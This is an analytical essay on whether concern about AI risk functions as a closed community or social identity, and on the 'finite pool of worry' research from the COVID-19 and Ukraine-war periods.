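- Phages leave clear spots on a plate of bacteria overnight, and any competent laboratory can count them. Much of an analyst's evidence was what a patient had said in private, as the analyst reported and interpreted it.
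- Universities and medical schools competed to hire phage researchers, whose skills were useful for other problems. Most analysts lived on fees from patients, whom colleagues often referred to them, so a break with the school could cost them income.

The phage group then broke up because it had succeeded, much as Mullins's model predicts. According to *The Phage Manifesto*, phage research dominated molecular biology into the 1970s with the help of many government grants. It declined partly because prominent scientists, who had valued the viruses mainly as a tool, moved on. The manifesto describes this with regret as the ruin of a field, but it is also what one would expect of people who cared more about a question than about a group.

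Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Some of the contrast also comes from the subject matter, since bacteria can divide every 20 minutes and a neurosis may take years to change. Psychoanalysts had no overnight test to adopt. People who study rare or future catastrophes also lack quick tests, so outside critics and rival employers matter even more for them.

### An insider's warning

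Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and his essays gave rise to the rationalist community, a movement of people who try to reason more accurately. His *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007) begins with a press allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. Since writing an encyclopedia isn't sinister, Yudkowsky looks for the cause in ordinary human nature. People favour their own group and admire its leaders too much, even when their cause is good. He argues that a group needs constant effort to resist this, just as a house in hot weather needs air conditioning to stay cool. This applies even to groups devoted to reason, and his example is the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand, which praised objectivity but became "semicultish".

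The essay's best idea is that cultishness comes in degrees. Yudkowsky would ask how much of it there is and where. He treats science the same way, asking whether journals are more likely to accept a paper because its author is famous, and how well hiding authors' names from reviewers prevents this. A movement can answer such questions about itself without admitting that its cause is worthless.

The essay is weak evidence, though. It offers an analogy and a few anecdotes, but no count of the causes that stayed open and no measure of how much effort that took. One reader objected that closure is a natural resting state only if there are more ways for a group to be cultish than sane, which nobody has shown. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several people say that Yudkowsky's essays provide the raw material for a cult, but the article also reports that he keeps his distance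 from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Some of the demand for an authority came from his readers, so a leader's good habits are not enough to keep a group open.

### What happened when the prophecy failed

Critics who compare the AI safety community to a doomsday sect can draw on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences.

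No saucer came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters now rang the newspapers. The psychologists concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, can respond to proof that they are wrong by recruiting harder. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

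Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, challenged nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (November 2025). He used Festinger's newly unsealed papers, including the observers' notes, to show that the group was recruiting eagerly before the flood date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a UFO magazine.

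The notes also show that the psychologists influenced what they were supposed to be observing. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

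Kelly argues that belief in the prophecy soon died. The group broke up, and Martin told the magazine *Saucerian* in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. She went on teaching for decades, but the 24 volumes of her collected messages neither describe the prophecy nor defend it. Later studies of other groups fit Kelly's argument better than the 1956 account. A Pentecostal group did not preach more after its prophecy failed, a Baha'i group shrank and lost conviction, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced recruitment.

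Kelly is most convincing about the earlier recruiting and the interference, because the researchers recorded both themselves. The claim about belief is weaker, since Martin's remark could just as easily be a reinterpretation as a retraction, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that all three became more committed to UFO belief in general, and that Kelly overstates the damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance. Jehovah's Witnesses have also continued as a group after several of their predicted dates passed. Still, Martin's group can no longer serve as proof that believers become more committed when a prediction fails.

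It is also an awkward model for AI risk. Martin named a day, and the next morning everyone could see that she was wrong. Most people who warn about AI give probabilities over years, so there is no single day when everyone can see whether they were wrong. This makes their mistakes harder to notice, including for themselves.

Kelly's findings also affect the rationalist community's own ideas. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on its forum LessWrong, points out that Yudkowsky had relied on the 1956 book for an essay on "evaporative cooling", the idea that doubters leave first after a setback and those who remain are more extreme on average. Suppose five members rate their conviction at 9, 9, 8, 4 and 3 out of 10, an average of 6.6. If the last two leave, the average rises to about 8.7, although nobody has changed their mind. This arithmetic doesn't depend on what happened in Chicago, and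 the loss of Adler's supporters in 1911 may be a better example of the effect.

### Signs of a closed community

Clubs and jargon are common in ordinary professions too, so the signs in this table are more informative:

| What to check | Specialized field | Closed community |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenters | Keep their posts and collaborators | Lose work, friends or membership |
| Judges of the work | Include editors and funders outside the group | Are nearly all members |
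| Replies to critics | Address the evidence | Explain the critic's motives or ignorance |
| Disputes | New results can overrule a founder | A founder's writings or approval settle them |
| Entry | Depends on skill | Depends on belief, with an insider to vouch for it |
| People who leave | Find other employers who want their skills | Have to start again |
| Failed predictions | Members record them and adjust | Members reinterpret or forget them |

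A group can show some of these signs and not others. Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who follow B. F. Skinner, founded their own journal in 1958, and *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* notes their relative isolation from mainstream psychology. But outsiders can repeat their experiments on how rewards change behaviour, so their separate journal is much less worrying than one whose findings no outsider can check.

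How a group treats dissenters is probably the best sign of whether it has become closed, and also the hardest to observe. People who expect to lose their standing often keep quiet or gradually leave, so a meeting without conflict may reflect either agreement or fear. An investigator has to find former members and ask why they left. Some will have grudges, so it helps to ask the same questions of people who left an ordinary profession, for comparison.

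## Whether AI risk concern has become a group identity

Two studies give much of the direct evidence on how closed the AI safety community is. One describes how the community recruits and rewards people, and the other measures who writes papers with whom. Neither surveyed members about how much the group matters to their self-image, so both are only indirect evidence about identity.

### How the community recruits

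In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety, and Shazeda Ahmed, a technology scholar then at Princeton, wanted to know what the money would do. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the people involved had long been "a tightly clustered community" outside the mainstream of AI research. With four Princeton colleagues, Ahmed went on to publish *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They call AI safety an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and they examine four of its activities:

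- **Career advice and web forums.** The careers site 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address them. On the forums, newcomers find people who take their worries seriously.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AI will match human abilities and how likely a disaster is.
- **Research.** Much of it appears on the forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on it.
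- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for solutions or arguments.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might learn about AI risk from a campus club, then find work through the job board and readers on the forum, all among people who already share the concern. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that recruits tended to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and read the same few books.

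This is a convincing account of how a small field can grow quickly while its members keep hearing similar views. It doesn't show that AI safety is unusually clannish, because the researchers chose to study one community in depth and not others, such as AI ethics. Researchers would need to study another field in the same way to learn which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety.

The researchers also take a side in the dispute. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed calls AI safety "a pretty niche set of ideas" that has taken hold of policymakers' imaginations. The paper came out in a special issue of *First Monday*, whose editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Burrell and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said the reason was that earlier reviewers had objected to papers that criticized the computing community or wrote about power.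 AI safety researchers likewise say they built their own forums because established academics used to dismiss them, so both groups responded to rejection by finding more sympathetic people to judge their work.

Ahmed's remarks suggest that many people take part without much sense of belonging. Some computer science professors accepted money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get a term off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were earnest, but not all identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk by Ahmed on preliminary findings from interviews with members. Such interviews should reveal more about identity than forum posts and job boards.

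### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025.
2. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442.
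3. They scored each paper by dividing its safety keywords by its total keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75, which makes it mixed. Only papers that score exactly 1 or 0 count as pure safety or pure ethics.
4. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, and dropped anyone with only one paper. This left 4,564 of 20,690 authors.
5. They linked authors who had written together and calculated homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same field.

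Homophily, the share of links that joined researchers in the same field, was 83.1 per cent. Of the links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts against each field's own figure but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, the two lower figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a field.

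The same arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one side or the other, yet Roytburg and Miller count 51 per cent of the authors in the network as mixed. They describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. If those labels were strict, there would be no links between the fields at all, because any paper linking them would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. Roytburg and Miller presumably put each mixed author on the side that author leaned towards. If so, about half of the researchers behind the 83.1 per cent figure have worked on both subjects.

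Some of the homophily is also built in, because the labels come from the same papers that create the links. Suppose two people write two papers together about jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules. Both get the safety label, and their link counts as choosing a collaborator from their own group. Roytburg and Miller found significantly more homophily than in networks where they shuffled the labels at random. Two groups of about these sizes would score roughly 51 per cent by chance. But shuffling separates the labels from the papers, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between 51 and 83 per cent is built in.

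The rest of the gap may be ordinary specialization. People who study fairness in hiring software write with others who study it, just as heart surgeons write with heart surgeons. The most useful comparison would be with two neighbouring specialties whose researchers have no quarrel, such as translation software and speech recognition. If they also score about 80 per cent, the figure is not evidence of a feud. Roytburg and Miller do not report such a comparison.

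Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results count authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and 88.1 per cent of them passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people would link the groups however one divided this network, so the concentration is very weak evidence of a split between safety and ethics.

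A third test gives better evidence that the two fields are somewhat separate. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected, compared with 23.6 per cent within safety. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. On this measure, AI ethics looks more like a collection of small groups than a rival camp.

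The safety authors in this network are also probably not the people critics have in mind. The safety keywords include "explainability", "testing" and "distributional shift" (a change in the data a system receives after training). Someone who makes medical scanners more reliable could count as a safety researcher without ever thinking about extinction. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition that left out general reliability work. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 on safety. Only 28 of those, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about the more dramatic dangers, such as AI that schemes against its developers or helps to make biological weapons. But both studies leave out unpublished papers and forum posts, where much of the work on extinction appears.

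Silva and Oduro confirm that the two fields use different language and different evidence. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts, and fewer than one in ten safety abstracts used the vocabulary of ethics. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro see this as a sign of whose suffering safety researchers consider important. One would also expect these numbers if safety researchers mostly test models and ethics researchers mostly study the people whom models affect. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition places most work on social bias under ethics, so they checked race separately and found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities.

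### Friends, funders and dissenters

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some researchers, especially in effective altruist and rationalist circles, live with, date and socialize online with one another almost exclusively. Many also depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, authors have to earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on the subject professionally.

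Close ties of this kind are one sign of identity a sceptic would look for, and they are stronger here than in most professions. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This habit has practical reasons. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that a stranger takes much longer to vet than someone he knows, and speed matters to people who think they have only a few years. Close ties also form in other fields, and academics often marry each other. But a person whose friends, landlord and funder all belong to one community has a lot to lose by falling out with it.

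AI safety research may get too little outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on how to make AI do what people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to disprove its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations at some length. The study was a pilot with a very small sample, which only Navaie coded. It also had no matching sample from the rest of AI research, where independent replication may be just as rare.

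If people concerned about AI risk were just repeating a group line, we would expect them to agree on the main questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field about what human-level AI would look like, what might go wrong and what the community should do. Many gave the standard answer that AI might escape human control, but more of them objected to standard views than the interviewer had expected. This is decent evidence that established people don't all think alike, but weaker evidence about newcomers, who risk more by disagreeing because they need references and grants.

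The community may also be growing too fast to stay closed. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. In Mullins's model of scientific specialties, members stop knowing one another and the community spirit fades at roughly this stage of growth.

### Names for friends and opponents

Labels often mark a group's borders, and "doomer" is mostly used by outsiders. Ahmed told Overthink that it refers to people who are certain AI will end horribly and want to stop building it, and that this wing of the community is not especially well funded. Many other members work at AI companies, which some who want to stop AI see as the problem. One label therefore covers people who disagree sharply about what to do.

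The opposite label is "accelerationist", for someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Unlike "doomer", it was adopted by the people it describes. From 2022 on, supporters of "effective accelerationism" added "e/acc", a joke about effective altruism, to their names on social media. Such a tag is a clear sign of an opinion-based group. It may also have strengthened the shared identity of people concerned about AI risk, by giving them a common opponent despite their disagreements about the risk.

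"P(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of disaster from AI, began as insiders' slang. A word that only members understand shows who belongs to a group, but it stops doing so once everyone uses it. Hendrix mentions that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate's majority leader, went round the room at a forum on AI and tried to get everyone to give a p(doom). By then, using the term was no longer much evidence that a speaker belonged to any group. Asking for a number can even work against group loyalty, because people who say 5 per cent and 90 per cent can't easily pretend to agree.

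The name "AI safety" also divides people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of the field, which is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would include work on biased hiring software, but they argue that researchers and organizations in the field talk in ways that conflict with it. So a person can spend a career making AI less harmful and still not count as working on AI safety. This could be an accident of history, since AI safety and research on harms like bias grew out of different disciplines, but it also makes it easier for each field to treat the other as an out-group.

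Many people who seem to be effective altruists don't call themselves that. Ahmed repeatedly met people in clothes with effective altruist logos who said something like "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." On some forums, members advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. The two kinds of refusal probably have different causes. Members may hide links to protect reputations, particularly after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. The people in branded clothes enjoy belonging without fully agreeing, although an opinion-based group is supposed to rest on agreement. This fits the critics' suspicion that friendship keeps people in the movement, but fits less well with the idea that members have to believe everything to stay.

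Ahmed also rejects the choice between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and says that many people who study the social effects of AI use neither label. A survey that offered only those two labels would show two camps partly because it forced everyone into one of them, as the climate survey did with believers and sceptics.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have put forward the most ambitious theory of what unites the people who worry about AI extinction. They call it the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven overlapping movements:

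- Transhumanism wants to use technology to improve human bodies and minds.
- Extropianism is an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the late 1980s and 1990s.
- Singularitarianism expects superhuman AI to transform the world.
- Cosmism hopes to spread intelligence through space.
- Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism make up the rest.

Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invest in AI, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). According to Torres, these companies grew out of the bundle's belief that such a machine will bring either utopia or extinction. On this view, people who warn of doom and people who race to build the machine share one vision of the future and differ mainly about whether the world is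 ready for it. Torres objects that a small group, mostly white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, designed this future for everyone else. Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle's ideas about intelligence to the eugenics movement.

Torres adds that the term "existential risk" can mislead outsiders, because some of these thinkers count any intelligent descendants of humans as humanity. By their definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. This criticism has some basis, since the usual definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. A few people do welcome the replacement of humans. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi about someone in the AI world who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge one day. Sun doesn't think this belief is common inside the AI companies.

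In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. They called the critique a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because several founders of AI companies did move in these circles and have said so. The complaint about lumping is stronger. People who want governments to ban advanced AI and people who want no restrictions make opposite demands and see each other as threats, even though they may have read the same books at 20.

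The critique is weak evidence that concern about AI risk is a social identity. Almost nobody seriously calls themselves a TESCREAList, and Torres told Hendrix that many employees of the AI companies either reject these visions or don't know how close they are to them. People can share an intellectual ancestry without feeling that they belong to a group. The ancestry of a worry also doesn't determine whether it is correct. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed modern statistics partly to promote eugenics, but correlation coefficients are still valid. The critique is most useful as a reason to ask what a writer means by "humanity" and "safe".

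### High-control splinter groups

A few groups near the rationalist community have gone much further than jargon and shared houses. The Asterisk article on rationalist cults counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Leverage Research, a Bay Area institute with at most a few dozen staff, dissolved in its original form in 2019. Former members have described intense psychological sessions with colleagues who also had power over their work.

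The most notorious group is the Zizians, a handful of people around the blogger Ziz LaSota. They combined fear of AI with militant veganism and their own theories of the mind. In 2019, several of them protested at a retreat of the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organization that they accused of betraying its principles. News reports have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a US Border Patrol agent and two of the group's associates. Prosecutors have charged several people.

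Together, these groups had perhaps a hundred people, in a community of thousands. To judge whether that is a lot, we would need the same count for other intense young subcultures, such as meditation retreats or radical political groups. The Zizians also regarded the main organizations in the field as enemies, so they are a poor guide to what those organizations demand of members. Still, ideas about AI may have made some people easier to control. If people believe the fate of the world depends on the work of a few, a leader can present sleep, savings and outside friends as luxuries. Belief in any sufficiently urgent catastrophe could have the same effect.

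### The wider public

Most people who worry about AI have never visited these forums. Sun describes a growing number of "AI populists", whose anger comes more from distrust of corporate power than from technical arguments about losing control of AI. They could still develop a shared identity, with technology companies as the out-group, much as farmers and environmentalists in Australia came together against fracking. This identity would differ from the AI safety community's, with other heroes and complaints.

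Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people outside the subculture) discusses an attack by someone whom "doomer" writings had influenced. Some members of the anti-AI public celebrated the attack, while people inside AI safety condemned it. The campaign group PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". If both sets of people felt that they belonged to one group, the insiders' disapproval would probably have had more influence on the rest. Public statements are an imperfect guide, though, because an organization has legal and political reasons to condemn violence whatever its supporters feel.

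In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats in the United States were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If worry about AI had become part of party identity, the two groups should differ as they do over climate change, so the survey is evidence against a partisan divide over AI in general. It is weaker evidence about a divide over extinction risk, because respondents who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking of jobs, privacy or children's homework.

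An even split between the parties doesn't rule out an identity that cuts across them. To find one, a survey would have to ask whether people identify with a side, which neither Pew's question nor the co-authorship studies measured. A pollster could adapt Bliuc and colleagues' questions about climate identity, put them to a national sample and to people who work in AI safety and AI ethics, and include an option for those who identify with no side. The survey would be worth repeating every year or two, because Americans' views on climate change took decades to divide by party, and the parties began to argue seriously about AI only recently.

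## Whether worry about one threat reduces worry about others

Critics also claim that other problems lose out when people take up AI risk. One possible reason is that people who worry about AI may worry less about other threats, such as climate change. If so, warnings of extinction could do damage even if editors and donors didn't change what they cover or fund. Psychologists have mostly studied this question by looking at whether people worry less about climate change during a recession, a pandemic or a war.

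### A limited supply of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear reduces older ones. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, whose 1991 paper was about whether people prefer bad events to happen together or spread out. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change, warning that campaigners who frightened people about global warming might make them care less about other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Americans worried more about terrorism and seemed to worry less about the environment and civil liberties.

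Weber's experimental evidence came from Argentine farmers, who rated several worries from 0 to 10 while they planned a season's crops. When the researchers added a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about national politics, although nothing had happened in politics. Farmers who worried more about one tended to worry less about the other, with a correlation of about −0.5 (−1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relation). But Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises* that only 14 farmers took part. With so few people, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 7 per cent of the time.

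The hypothesis has some other support. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people became more anxious about nuclear accidents and less anxious about global warming and even food additives, according to *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022).

Other psychologists expect worry about one threat to increase worry about others. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read about one kind of death also judged unrelated dangers to be more common. Psychologists call this spread of fear affect generalization.

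Another possibility is that attention is limited but worry isn't. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, call this the finite pool of attention. On this view, people who attend more to a new threat think, talk and read less about the old ones, but may be just as worried about them as before. A parent absorbed in a meeting may forget a sick child for an hour and still be very worried when someone asks. Weber, who popularized the idea of a finite pool of worry, co-wrote this paper questioning it.

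### Why the pandemic was a useful test

Much of the older evidence came from recessions. Ekinci and Van Lange cite a Pew survey in which the share of Americans who thought climate change was very serious fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009, as the economy fell into recession. They add that changing political messages could also explain the drop.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes conditions sharply enough for researchers to study the effects. The virus frightened people in nearly every country within weeks, and its arrival had nothing to do with climate policy. Several teams had surveyed people before the pandemic and could survey the same people again. But the pandemic changed many things at once, so if climate worry fell in 2020, the cause could have been fear of infection, a lost job or the disappearance of climate protests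 from the streets.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a survey finds that average climate worry was lower after the virus arrived. That fits the finite pool, but the hypothesis makes a more specific prediction, which is that the people who became most worried about the virus lost the most climate worry. Here are four invented people who rate their worries from 0 to 10:

| Person | New worry about the virus | Climate worry before | Climate worry after, if the pool is finite | Climate worry after, if something else lowered it |
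|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Dev | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

Average climate worry falls from 6 to 4.5 in both cases. If the pool of worry is finite, each person loses half a point of climate worry for every point of worry about the virus. In the last column, Ana, who isn't worried about the virus, loses as much as Dev, who is the most worried, so fear of the virus doesn't explain the fall well.

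The table also shows why a single survey can mislead. In both cases, the people most worried about the virus are still the most worried about the climate afterwards, because they were already anxious. A researcher who had only the later answers might conclude that fear spreads from one threat to another, even if the pool of worry is finite. An unchanged average doesn't rule out a finite pool either, since something else may have raised climate worry while the virus was lowering it.

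### Following the same people

Gregersen and colleagues came closest to the right test. They compared 7,998 Norwegians' answers from January 2020, before the coronavirus reached Norway, with the same people's answers from January 2021. Climate worry fell slightly. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the second survey, 2,065 of these people also said how worried they were that they or their relatives would catch the virus. Climate worry had not fallen more among those who worried more about infection. The correlation between worry about relatives catching the virus and the change in climate worry was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Consistent with this, climate worry fell among people born before 1980 but not significantly among younger people, who were no less worried about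 the virus than most of the older groups.

This is good evidence against the finite pool hypothesis, although it has gaps. The researchers asked about infection only once, so they didn't measure how much each person's worry had risen. This is a lesser problem, because few Norwegians can have worried much about catching the virus in January 2020. A more serious problem is that most were not very worried about catching it in 2021 either, and such mild worry would not have reduced other worries much even if the pool were finite. Some may also have worried more about their jobs than about infection, which the study did not test.

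For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. The average answer didn't change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change is. On the fourth, about how serious it is for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real. In June 2020, 55 per cent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33 per cent thought the reverse.

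These are averages, and they measure how serious people think climate change is rather than how much it worries them. Evensen and colleagues concede that climate protests, Australian wildfires and new British climate laws might have raised concern while the virus lowered it. But people who had heard about the protests or fires had not changed their views more than people who hadn't.

The researchers suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, so familiar that a new crisis no longer displaces it. If so, the hypothesis could still be true, but it would be much less alarming, because a new fear could displace only newer or weaker worries.

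### Worry and priority

The best evidence that one threat can crowd out others concerns people's priorities. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) compared the same people's answers in a large British panel in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (economic growth should come first) to 10 (the environment should come first), their answers moved an average of about a quarter of a point towards growth. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

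Some of the results seem to fit the idea of a finite pool of worry. The move towards growth was strong among people who, before the pandemic, had expected to manage their living costs but then came to doubt it. But people who were already worried about living costs also moved towards growth, whether or not they were still worried in June. People who were unemployed both before and after the outbreak moved towards the environment.

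Both questions force a trade-off. A person can name only one most important issue, so a new emergency will push climate change out of first place for some people even if nobody has become less worried about it. A drop in the share of people who put climate change first can still matter a great deal, because governments look at what voters put first, but it doesn't by itself show that people are less worried.

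### What people read, shared and thought about

Attention to climate change clearly fell after the virus arrived. Evensen and colleagues counted words in about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Even the highest monthly share in the second period was below the lowest in the first.

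The climate percentage probably fell because people wrote fewer tweets about the climate, not because the total grew. Tweets with the word "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total, so adding them to the usual tweets would hardly have changed the percentage. The total would have had to more than double for the number of climate tweets not to have fallen.

The fall on Facebook was larger. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that Americans shared there and found that sharing about climate change dropped by 80 per cent as the virus spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. Some of the drop may have occurred because news outlets, which have limited space, published fewer climate stories.

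Sisco and colleagues tracked both attention and worry during the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, gives results from 15,271 survey responses in six cities. When daily cases rose, people thought about climate change and terrorism less, but they worried about terrorism as much as before and about climate change very slightly more.

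People thought about these threats only very slightly less as cases rose, by a few hundredths of a point for a tenfold rise. They also thought and talked more about the economy and unemployment, presumably because they saw job losses as part of the pandemic. A new threat can therefore reduce attention to unrelated problems and increase attention to related ones.

Research on the emotions in tweets gives more support to the finite pool of worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite Smirnov and Hsieh, who found that people discussed climate change less on social media as COVID-19 cases rose. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examined nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022. The tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after the researchers accounted for news coverage, hurricanes,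 wildfires and the 2020 US election. The effect weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

But each day's tweets come from whoever chose to write that day. If the most anxious people switched to writing about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even if nobody had become less worried about it. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts through several surges.

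### Whether fear spreads instead

Several surveys seem to support affect generalization. In an American sample of 5,059 people, also in the supplement, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change, after adjusting for party, ideology, age and other differences. It went with only 0.17 points more worry about the economy and no significant increase in worry about illegal immigration. If fear simply spread, one would expect more worry about immigration too. Politics may explain some of this pattern, since the Americans most worried about the virus tended to be liberal, and adjusting for party and ideology may not remove all of that difference.

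*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) used national surveys from 28 European countries. Climate concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021, and people who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. The researchers conclude that fear of the virus reinforced climate worry. That is possible, but the invented table shows that the same link can appear without one fear increasing the other, if anxious people worry more about both.

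The war in Ukraine was another test. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys across the European Union from January 2022, just before the invasion, and that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 countries and fell in none, although the summer between the surveys was exceptionally hot and dry. The rise was slightly smaller in countries near the fighting, which is weak evidence for a finite pool of worry, since people there had more to fear from the war. Concern about climate change also seems to have lasted. *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver* (2025), a survey of nearly 8,000 people in five EU countries by the think tank Bruegel, found that climate concern had not changed significantly between 2020 and 2024.

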